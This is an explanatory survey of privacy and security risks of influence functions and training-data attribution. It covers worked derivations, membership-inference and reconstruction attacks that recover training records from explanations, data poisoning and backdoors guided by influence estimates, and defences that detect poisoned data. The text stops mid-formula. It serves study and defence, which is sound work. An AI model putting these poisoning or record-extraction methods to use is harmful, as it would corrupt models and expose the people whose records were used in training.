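# Security and privacy risks of training-data attribution and influence estimation

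## What influence scores are and who can see them

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much individual training examples affected a machine-learning model's behaviour. A developer may want to know which documents led a language model to a false answer, or which patient records pushed a hospital's model towards a bad prediction. For a given behaviour, an attribution method assigns each training example a number called an influence score. Developers use these scores to debug models, find mislabelled data and choose what to train on next. Researchers have also proposed using them to set payments to data providers.

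Influence scores contain information about particular records, and often about the people behind them. A high score may identify someone whose record was unusual. Attackers may use high scores to choose which examples to alter. If payment depends on scores, data providers have a reason to inflate them. Defenders can also use the scores to look for malicious data or to drop records that a model has memorized. How much these risks and uses matter depends on what a score measures and who can see it.

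### Leaving one example out

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it. The resulting change in a chosen behaviour, such as the error on one test question, is the example's leave-one-out effect.

Suppose four people report the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a model with a single parameter θ predicts the same value, θ, for everyone. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. Here it is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$ for a person with value $z$. Training finds the θ with the lowest average loss, which here is the mean, 4.

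Removing the 10 and retraining lowers the fitted value from 4 to 2, and the loss on 10 rises by 14, from 18 to 32. Removing the 3 instead raises the fitted value to only 4.33, and the loss on 3 rises by about 0.39, from 0.5 to about 0.89.

Both of those rises are cases of self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. Researchers use it to measure memorization. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) uses a closely related definition, in which an algorithm memorizes an example's label if adding that example to the rest of the dataset greatly changes the prediction for it. The model above fits the 10 badly, but it would fit it far worse without that person's record. Its fit to the 3 depends mostly on neighbouring records.

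Retraining once per example would take a developer with a million examples a million extra training runs, and even that would not be enough because training involves chance. Estimating memorization with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs per example, or about a hundred for a standard deviation of 0.1.

### The influence function

An influence function replaces retraining with a formula. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to find data points that distort a regression, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

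It needs two ideas from calculus. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L$, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. With one parameter, it is a slope. The Hessian, $H$, lists how fast those slopes change, for the loss averaged over the training set. It measures curvature. Where curvature is high, a small move away from the best fit raises the loss a lot.

Instead of deleting an example $z$ outright, give it a little extra weight ε. If $R$ is the average loss, the new best parameters minimize $R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. At a minimum the slope is zero, so

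$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

At the old parameters, $\hat\theta$, the slope of $R$ was already zero. After a small move Δ it is roughly $H\Delta$. Put that into the equation, drop the tiny terms that multiply ε by Δ, and solve:

$$\Delta\approx-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\,\varepsilon.$$

So the parameters shift, per unit of added weight, by minus the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. Each of $n$ examples starts with weight $1/n$, which makes deletion the case $\varepsilon=-1/n$. To get from the parameter shift to the change in some measured behaviour $f$, multiply by the gradient of $f$:

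$$f(\text{without } z)-f(\text{with } z)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

For the value 10, the gradient at θ = 4 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore gives a shift of −6/4 = −1.5. The loss on 10 has slope −6, so the estimated rise in that loss is (−6) × (−1.5) = 9. The same sums for all four people give:

| Value left out | Exact shift in θ | Estimated shift | Exact rise in loss on that value | Estimated rise |
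|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +0.50 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −2.00 | −1.50 | 14.00 | 9.00 |

The estimates are all too small, for two reasons. The formula uses the curvature of all four examples, although deleting one removes a quarter of it. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single Newton step, an update that uses only the remaining data's curvature. Here it divides the size of the estimated shift, 1.5, by ¾, which gives exactly 2. The formula also treats the loss as a straight line. With a slope of −6, the true shift of −2 would raise the loss by 12, and the loss's curvature adds the other 2.

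A linear approximation can be badly wrong when the removed example is extreme. Removing the 10 moves the fitted value from 4 to 2, but the loss on 3 stays the same because 3 is one unit from each. The formula predicts that this loss, which starts at only 0.5, will fall by 1.5.

Still, the table ranks the values correctly, because exact and estimated self-influence both grow with the square of the distance from the mean. The 10 is six times as far from the mean as the 3, so its self-influence is 36 times as large. With a thousand values instead of four, the estimated shift would also be within 0.1% of the exact one. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and researchers disagree about how far to trust the estimates for them.

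Outliers tend to have high influence scores. Koh and Liang point out that in logistic regression, a training example has more influence if the model's loss on it is high. It also has more influence if its gradient points in a direction in which the other examples vary little, because little else in the data constrains the parameters in that direction. In ordinary least-squares regression, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a single outlier can shift the parameters arbitrarily far.

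Influence scores can single out a few people in a large dataset, as Koh and Liang's hospital example shows. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children under ten. Three of the four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The model's parameters did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. When Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patients. Such scores are useful for debugging, but they also point to four real patients.

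### From four numbers to billions of parameters

A Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a billion-parameter model's Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. It may also have no inverse, because many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well. Attribution methods for large models differ mostly in how they work around these two problems.

The simplest option, which takes the least computation, is to leave out curvature and multiply the training example's gradient by the test example's gradient. This gradient dot product is large when a training step on one example would also lower the loss on the other. TracIn adds up such products over copies of the model saved at different points in training. Leaving out curvature loses information, however. When Koh and Liang dropped the Hessian in a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, every 7 in the training set appeared to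 help the model recognize a test 7, even though many of them hurt.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the curvature but compresses it. It approximates each layer's curvature separately by combining two small matrices, one for the signals that enter the layer and one for the gradients that come back to it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two million entries replace a trillion. A correction step re-estimates the curvature along the main directions of those matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compute scores for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest models in earlier work had 300 million.

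TRAK shrinks the gradients instead. As *TRAK* (2023) lays out the procedure, the user trains or obtains one or more models, computes a gradient for each example, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, and combines the results. Random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and it leaves a matrix small enough to invert directly. For one model the score of training example $i$ is

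$$\phi_{\text{test}}^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where the φs are projected gradients, Φ stacks those of the whole training set, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. The last factor shrinks the scores of examples that the model already predicts with confidence. Surprising examples again come out on top.

Data valuation gives each example or provider a score for its contribution, often to decide payment. *Data Shapley* (2019) rejects one such score, the leave-one-out value, as inequitable. This value is the performance lost when one source is removed from the dataset. If two providers supply the same record and the model needs only one copy, removing either changes nothing, so both are valued at zero. The Data Shapley value instead averages a source's contribution over all the subsets of the data it could join, giving each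 subset size equal weight. Each of the two providers then gets credit for the subsets that lack the other's copy. The values also add up to the performance of the model trained on all the data, which helps when dividing a fixed sum of money.

Compute is no longer much of an obstacle to producing some influence score for a very large model. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient dot products and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. This run tested speed over 512 training sequences. They tested accuracy on smaller models by replaying a training run with one sequence missing and comparing the actual changes in loss with the scores. On GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the best method reached a rank correlation of 0.845, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

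Other groups avoid gradients or the Hessian. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) learn small adjustments to a model's internal activations that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data, then use them to infer the influence of single examples. Their largest setting had about 11.4 million training examples. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) perturb a model's parameters many times and record which examples' losses rise and fall together.

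It is less clear what the scores mean at this scale. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the derivation above does not strictly apply. The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the better-behaved Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and add a damping term λ to make it invertible. Damping alone changes the result. In the four-number example, λ = 0.5 would cut the estimated shift from −1.5 to −1. According to Grosse and colleagues, scores of this kind track the proximal Bregman response function, which is the change that follows if a developer gives one example extra weight while penalizing any move away from the model's current parameters and outputs. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped scores as exact for this quantity. A score can therefore be accurate for a small local adjustment but not for retraining from scratch. Deng and colleagues say it is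 unclear whether scores still approximate the leave-one-out effect after all the changes made for speed.

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mix. They argue that an estimate for one of these changes doesn't support a conclusion about another. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects, so adding up individual scores can greatly understate the influence of one person or attacker who supplied many of them.

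### Membership inference, poisoning and differential privacy

Membership inference is an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in a dataset, usually a model's training set. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the dataset was a patient at one clinic. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes early attacks as comparing the model's loss on the record with one fixed cutoff, on the assumption that models have lower loss on data they were trained on.

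A fixed loss cutoff fails in the four-number example. The 10 was in the training data but has a loss of 18, while a 5, which was not, has a loss of 0.5, the same as the training value 3. A better test compares the observed loss of 18 with the losses on 10 of a model trained with that record and one trained without it. Those losses are 18 and 32, and their difference is the record's self-influence.

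The likelihood-ratio attack tests whether a record was in a model's training data, allowing for randomness in training. The attacker trains many shadow models on similar data, some with the record and some without it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes the next steps for a classifier. The attacker takes the probability $p$ that each model gives to the record's true class and converts it to $\log(p/(1-p))$. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it. If the ratio of the real model's likelihoods under the two curves passes a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the record and checks whether the real model is unusually confident compared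 with them. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls the likelihood-ratio attack the primary benchmark for newer methods.

Researchers often report the share of real members that such an attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members, known as the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. Average accuracy can hide the worst cases, because an attack that does little better than guessing on most people may still identify, almost without error, a few who are likely to be outliers.

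In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds training data so that the trained model misbehaves, either in general or on one chosen input. A backdoor is misbehaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase or a small mark in an image, so tests without the trigger will not show it. Koh and Liang's paper links poisoning to influence functions through a second formula, which estimates how a model's loss on a test example would change if someone edited a training example instead of removing it.

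Differential privacy is a guarantee that one record barely changes the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. In its basic form, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[\text{output from one dataset is in }S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[\text{output from the other is in }S].$$

This epsilon is unrelated to the small weight in the derivation above. A smaller epsilon gives a stronger guarantee. If $S$ is the set of outputs that lead an attacker to declare someone a member, the definition limits membership inference. At 1% false positives, the true-positive rate cannot exceed about 1.1% for an epsilon of 0.1, or about 2.7% for an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may be much less accurate than it allows.

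Publishing the exact mean of the four numbers would give no such guarantee, since removing the 10 changes the answer from 4 to 2 every time. A publisher could limit each value to a fixed range and add enough random noise to obscure the largest shift one person could cause. The guarantee covers only the protected algorithm's output. If a developer trains a model with differential privacy and then computes influence scores from the raw records, the scores use those records again and need their own protection.

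### Who can see and change what

Most of the methods above require the model's parameters and the training examples, so normally only the model's owner can run them. Other people get only what the owner releases, such as a score shown next to an answer, a list of the most influential documents, or a payment. An attacker who gets none of these can compute scores on a substitute, called a proxy model, but those scores may not hold for the real model.

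Some evidence suggests that influence scores computed on a small model carry over to larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that data influences models consistently across scale, and Deng and colleagues describe a method that uses a 125-million-parameter model to score examples and select training data for models about ten times larger. Matlin and colleagues, who want developers to map abilities back to their sources, concede that such maps could guide targeted poisoning. The roles below can overlap, since a contributor who receives a payment statement has also seen a score.

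| Actor | What the actor sees | What the actor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who sees scores | Released scores, rankings or payments, and perhaps the model's answers; not the parameters or the full training data | Nothing in the training data; only the questions to ask, where the owner computes scores on request |
| Data contributor | Its own records, and often the scores or payments for them | Its own records, which it can alter, duplicate or withhold |
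| Attacker with a proxy model | The whole of the proxy, including influence scores computed on it, and public or similar data; little of the real model | Examples placed where the owner is likely to collect them |
| Model owner | The parameters, the training data and every score | The training data, the model, the attribution method and what to release |

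## Three views of influence estimation as a security risk

Researchers disagree about who gains or loses from influence scores. The privacy view is that a result computed from private records is itself sensitive, and that releasing it or acting on it without a formal guarantee exposes the people in those records. The defender view is that attribution helps a model's owner more than an attacker, because the owner has the real model and data. The sceptical view is that influence estimates for large networks are too inaccurate to help either side much.

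### Influence results as sensitive data

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) starts from the observation that an explanation of a model's decision depends on the training data, so it can reveal more about that data than a user needs to understand the decision. The paper also cites a 2008 precedent, in which researchers showed that aggregate statistics alone could reveal whether a person's DNA was in a genetic dataset.

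Some explanations score how much each feature of the input mattered. An attacker can learn from these scores, but only through a statistical test. The scores tend to be less spread out for training records, partly because training pushes the model's decision boundary away from them. Explanations based on influence functions instead show the user the training records that mattered most, which Shokri and colleagues call "a clear leakage of training data". They found that a training record often appears in the explanation of the model's prediction for it, so an attacker who asks about someone in the dataset may get that person's record back. Unusual records also influence more of the model's decisions, which puts members of minorities at particular risk.

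Keeping the scores secret may not be enough. Suppose a hospital uses its patients' records to decide which public data is most relevant, then trains a model on only that public data. The model can still leak information about the patients, even though it is never trained on their records. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on the scores, the chosen subset and the finished model in pipelines of this kind. All three leaked information about who was in the private target set. Differentially private versions of the selection methods reduced the leakage.

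The attackers in both studies start with a lot of information. In the membership tests by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker has the candidate records and knows that half of them were in the training set. Wahdany and colleagues give the attacker the whole public pool, the candidate target records and the selection method. Their attack on the finished model requires planting some examples in the pool as well. Averaging a score over thousands of private records also reduces leakage, because each record barely changes the average. Selection with TRAK leaked much less for large target sets than for small ones.

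But hospitals and banks often have small target sets, and a publisher rarely knows what an attacker already holds. This is the best argument for a formal guarantee. A failed attack shows only that one attacker failed, while differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from the protected output, whatever else they know.

### The defender's advantage

An attacker who can add only a few training examples needs those examples to have a strong effect on the targeted prediction. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses this to detect which predictions are under attack. Most predictions depend weakly on many training examples, while an attacked prediction depends strongly on a small group. The method therefore looks for predictions whose highest influence scores are unusually far above the median.

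Hammoudeh and Lowd assume an attacker who may know all the clean training data and the training settings, and who lacks only the random seed, which fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. The attacker therefore has to use substitute models to build examples that work on average over many possible training runs, while the defender can inspect the one run that took place. Many real attackers would know less than this. People often describe the defender's advantage more broadly, as having the real model and data while the attacker has only proxies. That description assumes a weaker attacker than Hammoudeh and Lowd do.

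They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and alters images to change one prediction while keeping the images' measured influence low, as estimated on substitute models. The defence became only slightly worse at finding the altered images, with the area under its precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect detector) falling from 0.73 to 0.68. Limiting the images' influence took extra memory, which forced the attacker to use fewer altered images and fewer saved copies of the substitute models. Those reductions alone cut the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%.

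This is decent evidence, but it comes from one adaptive attack on small images. Hammoudeh and Lowd say their defence may fail if there are too few malicious examples to stand out, or so many (for example, 10% of the data) that they no longer look like outliers. It would also fail against examples that change the prediction without looking more influential than clean ones. Whether attackers can make such examples is, in their view, an empirical question.

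Li, Li and colleagues (2024) add in *Delta-Influence* that however well an attacker hides the malicious data, the attack has to change some prediction, and users or testers may notice it at that point. Their method needs only one affected prediction to start tracing the data responsible.

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) make the opposing argument in *Infusion*, where they used influence functions to make small edits to training data that change a model's behaviour. They write that "an adversary need only find one successful combination", while defenders must guard against all of them. The attacker's proxy model need not match the target exactly, and anyone can download an open-weight model to use as a proxy. Their results give this argument limited support so far. Edits made for one type of network worked only weakly and inconsistently on another. The researchers also concede that there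 is no good evidence that current attacks would survive full pretraining.

Needing only one success helps an attacker most when attempts are easy to make and the attacker can see which ones worked. An attacker can easily practice on a proxy, but only success on the real training run counts, and an outsider may get only one attempt at that and may not find out for months whether it worked. A defender who waits for a bad prediction has already let the attack succeed once, and a backdoor with a secret trigger may give no earlier sign. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method can flag a target before any harm is done, but only among the inputs the defender thinks to check. The defender's advantage therefore seems greater in investigating an attack than in preventing one.

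### How accurate the estimates are

The influence function divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, which makes sense at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. A neural network's loss is non-convex, with some directions that are almost flat and others that curve downwards. Dividing by a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000, so a tiny error in the gradient or the curvature can swamp the score. Dividing by −0.001 also reverses the gradient's sign. Early stopping, which is common, adds a further error.

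Damping stabilizes the calculation. Adding 0.1 to a curvature of 0.001, for example, cuts the multiplier from 1,000 to about 10. But Deng and colleagues note that accuracy is sensitive to the amount of damping and that there is no clear ground truth to tune it against. Different starting parameters, a different order of examples or even rounding errors during training can also change the scores, sometimes by more than the effect they are meant to measure. Averaging over several models helps but takes more computation.

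Separate scores can understate a group's joint effect even in a simple model. Suppose a second person with the value 10 joins the four people in the earlier example, which makes the mean 5.2. Removing one of the 10s raises the loss on the value 10 by 6.48. Removing both raises it by 20.48, more than three times as much, because when only one is removed, the other still pulls the mean toward 10.

Doubts about accuracy grew as researchers moved beyond the small networks Koh and Liang had tested. According to Deng and colleagues, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu et al., 2021) showed that the estimates are sensitive to model size and training settings. In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues argued that in deep networks the scores track the proximal Bregman response function, the local adjustment described earlier,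 rather than the leave-one-out effect. Some later work accepts this. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats a score as the model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

Even with this change of question, the scores sometimes fail. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested several estimators on a task they had designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained 30 networks to tell frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. The networks then classified every new handwritten zero as an airplane, which they could only have learned from those 150 images. Yet no standard estimator consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions put frogs at the top.

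The networks had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was tiny, which made their gradients and scores tiny too. Dividing each gradient by its length fixed most of the problem and improved detection by up to 25 times. Because this failure had a specific cause and a simple fix, it is weaker evidence for the sceptical view than it first appears.

Influence estimation has given mixed results on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that several methods did poorly on fine-tuned models at finding harmful training data, tracing outputs to the right class of examples and detecting backdoor triggers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) reply in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* that these tests averaged scores over all the model's layers. Averaging lets a layer with large scores dominate the result, and scores with opposite signs can cancel out.

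Researchers added noise to eight language datasets, fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of examples with the most harmful influence scores, and retrained. Middle attention layers gave better scores than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended. Two other ways of combining the layers' scores often worked better than averaging them. One ranks the training examples within each layer for each validation example, then adds up the ranks. The other gives votes only to the examples that each layer ranks as most harmful. These experiments tested noisy data, so they don't show that the same changes would find a backdoor.

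In the most careful test so far, *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took cases that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, and checked whether influence scores could find the removed sentences. For each case, they ranked sentences by how much more each influenced the correct answer than a wrong one.

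| What the model had learned | Best share of removed-type sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | 35% on a general corpus, 26% on Wikipedia |

A plain keyword search found the sentences with "himself" and similar words perfectly, but did worse than the best influence method on most other tasks. K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, was the most consistent influence method, and gradient similarity without curvature was the weakest.

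Many of the apparent misses were relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Facts were also hard to isolate, because removing the supporting sentences cut accuracy by only three or four percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed per model size, so some of these figures could change with other seeds.

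Other results look much better. Liu and colleagues' scores for GPT-2 were accurate, but their test replayed a single training run, which removes the chance differences between runs. Scores can therefore accurately predict the effect of a small change to a known run and still be poor at finding the source of a fact. None of these results establishes that attackers and defenders both gain little from influence estimation, and Sindlinger and colleagues do not claim this. They warn that influence estimates could help people manipulate data or make harmful removal requests, and that mistaken estimates could lead to unfair payments or blame.

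### Inaccurate scores can still leak

The three views are compatible in places. For example, someone can recover a record exactly from an inaccurate estimate. In the original four-number example, the damped estimate for removing the 10 is −1, only half the true shift. The formula for the estimate is $(4-z)/6$, where $z$ is the person's value. Anyone who knows the mean, the number of people and the damping can set this equal to −1 and find that $z$ is 10.

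The same can happen in practice. One selection method that Wahdany and colleagues attacked scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. The score isn't meant to estimate the effect of training, but it can reveal which private image was closest. Such a score can leak private data whether or not it estimates influence accurately.

Attackers and defenders can also tolerate some error. A defender can retrain without the suspicious examples to see whether the bad behaviour is gone, and an attacker can test edits on a proxy. Li and colleagues report that EK-FAC and TRAK often fail to find malicious data when applied directly, but they built their own method on EK-FAC.

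### Seven questions

The disagreements that remain come down to evidence on seven questions.

1. Do published influence results reveal training records in ordinary use, as the privacy view predicts, or only when an attacker can ask unlimited questions about a small dataset?
2. Can influence scores pick out the people most exposed to privacy attacks, which would give defenders a useful warning, or do they match real attacks too poorly, as sceptics would expect?
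3. Does removing high-risk records protect the people who remain, which would favour the defender view, or does it expose others and so strengthen the case for a formal guarantee?
4. Does private data stay private when it only guides data selection, or can an attacker identify people from the selected data or the finished model, as the privacy view holds?
5. Can an attacker use influence estimates from a proxy to poison a large model through its full training, as Rosser and colleagues suspect, or does the effect fade, as defenders and sceptics would predict?
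6. Can influence estimates find enough poisoned data to stop an attack without discarding much clean data, as the defender view holds, or do they miss it in large models, as sceptics would expect?
7. Can people who gain from influence scores falsify them with only the access they normally have, which would count against the defender view, or does the owner's control of the model and data prevent it?

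## Do published influence results reveal training records?

Some systems explain a prediction by showing the training examples that influenced it most. A doctor who asks why a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted to hospital might see the five past patients with the highest influence scores. Other systems release only numbers, such as a value for each contributor's data. Both kinds of output can leak information about the training data, but displayed records leak far more, sometimes in response to a single query.

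### Records that appear in their own explanations

The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that when a training record appears in its own explanation, an attacker can be certain that the model was trained on it. This is because the system can display only records it holds.

Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training records, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a system displays, for any queried value, the record whose removal would change the loss on that value most, in either direction. For the value 10 it displays the 10, since removing that record changes the loss by 14 and removing any other changes it by at most 5.5. For the value 3 it displays the 1, because removing the 3 changes the loss by only 0.39 and removing the 1 changes it by 1.5. If all four values are queried, the 10 is the only one for which the system displays the matching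 record.

Shokri and colleagues measured how often a training record appears in its own explanation for models trained with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. They used three datasets. They took 2,000 training records each from Hospital, which contains records of diabetic patients, and Adult, which contains census records labelled by income. Dog/Fish contains 1,800 training pictures, each of which a pre-trained neural network had turned into 2,048 numbers. They computed exact leave-one-out scores by retraining the model once without each record. They then requested an explanation for every training record and checked whether that record was among the one, five or ten most influential.

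| Records | Share of dataset | Revealed with 1 example shown | With 5 shown | With 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog/Fish, all** | 100% | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Birds | 0.6% | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| Clownfish | 1% | 14% | 30% | 33% |
| Lionfish | 1% | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| **Hospital, all** | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Under 10 years old | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Aged 10 to 20 | 0.7% | 23% | 62% | 95% |
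| Asian American | 0.6% | 33% | 70% | 95% |
| **Adult, all** | 100% | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 21% | 40% | 48% |
| Black | 10% | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| Under 20 years old | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

This attack needs only one ordinary query per person. The attacker must already have the person's record and learns only whether it was in the training data, but being in the Hospital dataset reveals that the person has diabetes.

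Small groups were often, but not always, more exposed than average. People under 20 in Adult were almost completely safe. Only 3 of the 2,510 people of that age in the full dataset earned more than $50,000, and none of the three was in any training set. The model could therefore learn from many similar records that young people have low incomes, and removing one of those records changed little. Black people in Adult were also less exposed than average. Shokri and colleagues give a similar reason, that this group's labels were easier to predict because 12% of its members had high incomes, compared with 25% of everyone.

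Exposure seems to depend more on how poorly the other records predict someone's label than on the size of the person's group. The pictures that were repeatedly exposed fit this account. They included a bear, a bird and a beaver eating fish, and a picture labeled "fish" that prominently showed a dog. The figures for the smallest groups are rough because each training set contained only about 11 pictures of birds, or about four patients under ten years old, although Shokri and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

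### Reconstructing the training set

An attacker without any candidate records can search for training records by requesting explanations for other inputs. Shokri and colleagues tried 1,000 random inputs, with ten training records shown for each, and recovered only less than 2% of the training records for Dog/Fish and about 3% for Hospital. Random images look like noise, so the explanations showed the training images that most resembled noise. Realistic inputs recovered many more records, but the same influential ones eventually kept reappearing.

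In the four-number example, the 10 is the top explanation for every value except those between 1.5 and 3.5. At exactly 3, it has no influence, because the loss is the same whether or not the 10 was in the training data. An attacker who has already found the 10 can therefore get around this by asking about 3, and the system will display the 1.

The reconstruction attack recovers training records one at a time. After finding a record, the attacker uses the reported influence scores to work out which inputs that record does not influence. In logistic regression, these are the inputs for which the model gives the same prediction with and without the record, a condition that is a linear equation in the input's features. The attacker then queries only inputs that satisfy this equation, finds another record, and adds a second equation. Each new record removes one dimension from the space of inputs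 the attacker can query, so with $n$ features the attack stops after roughly $n$ records.

This explains the large differences in the results:

| Dataset | Features | Training records | Records recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog/Fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1,790 | 99.4% |
| Adult | 104 | 2,000 | 91.5 on average | 4.6% |
| Hospital | 127 | 2,000 | 81.1 on average | 4.0% |

Dog/Fish had more features than records, so the attack could recover almost all of them. For some datasets, no attacker could do better than this method. In the four-number example, which has only one dimension, the 2 and the 3 are never the top explanation for any question.

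The Dog/Fish result also requires that the attacker see numerical scores and be able to submit any list of features, including lists that match no real picture. Shokri and colleagues used as many queries per recovered record as there were features, or about 3.7 million in total for Dog/Fish. Hiding the scores or accepting only a few thousand queries would stop this version of the attack.

Their other method starts from one known training record instead of invented inputs. The attacker asks for that record's explanation, then asks about each record in the explanation, and so on. The training set can be treated as a graph, with an arrow from each record to the five records that explain it. The attacker can recover only the records that can be reached by following arrows from the starting record. In each dataset, most arrows led into one main cluster, in which every record could be reached from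 every other, and an attacker usually recovered little more than that cluster. It contained on average 50 records in Dog/Fish, 167 in Adult and 228 in Hospital. For Adult and Hospital, this is two to three times as many as the first method found.

In Adult, 1,568 of the 2,000 records appeared in no training record's explanation, not even their own. The corresponding number was 727 in Hospital and 1,364 in Dog/Fish. Almost exactly as many records were missing from their own explanations, so a record missing from its own explanation very rarely appeared in another record's. Ordinary questions therefore mostly reveal a fixed group of influential records, which made up about a fifth of Adult but nearly two-thirds of Hospital.

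### Scores released without records

Even when contributors receive only a value for their own data, that value can reveal whether a particular person is in the dataset, because each record's value depends on the other records.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, studied whether published values reveal training records for a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test example from the K most similar training records. For this classifier, the Data Shapley value has an exact, fast formula known as KNN-Shapley. Suppose there are two possible labels, one test example and one training record with the correct label. The record raises accuracy from 50%, the result of guessing, to 100%, so its value is 0.5. If a second record with the correct label is added, the two split the gain and are worth 0.25 each. The first contributor can tell from the lower value that someone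 else has joined.

In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the attacker submits a copy of the target person's record and receives a value for it. If the original is already in the dataset, the copy adds less, so its value tends to be lower. To decide whether a value is low, the attacker computes values on similar datasets with and without the target's record, then applies a likelihood-ratio test like the one used against trained models.

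The experiments covered nine datasets and eight values of K, with 200 members and 200 non-members each time. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Across the 72 combinations of dataset and K, the attack's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 and was above 0.7 in only two. In thirty it was 0.55 or lower, and random guessing would sometimes reach 0.55 with samples of this size.

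This is modest leakage on very small datasets, although Wang and colleagues call their attack a proof of concept and expect that others could improve it. AUROC is also an average, which makes it a poor measure of the risk to the most vulnerable people. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, recommends also reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower. By that standard, the KNN-Shapley results leave the worst-case risk unknown.

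### Private versions of influence scores

How much noise it takes to protect a person depends on that person's influence. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) gives the standard bound for Gaussian noise. If removing person $i$ changes a published result by $\alpha_i$, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then that person's epsilon is at most

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)},$$

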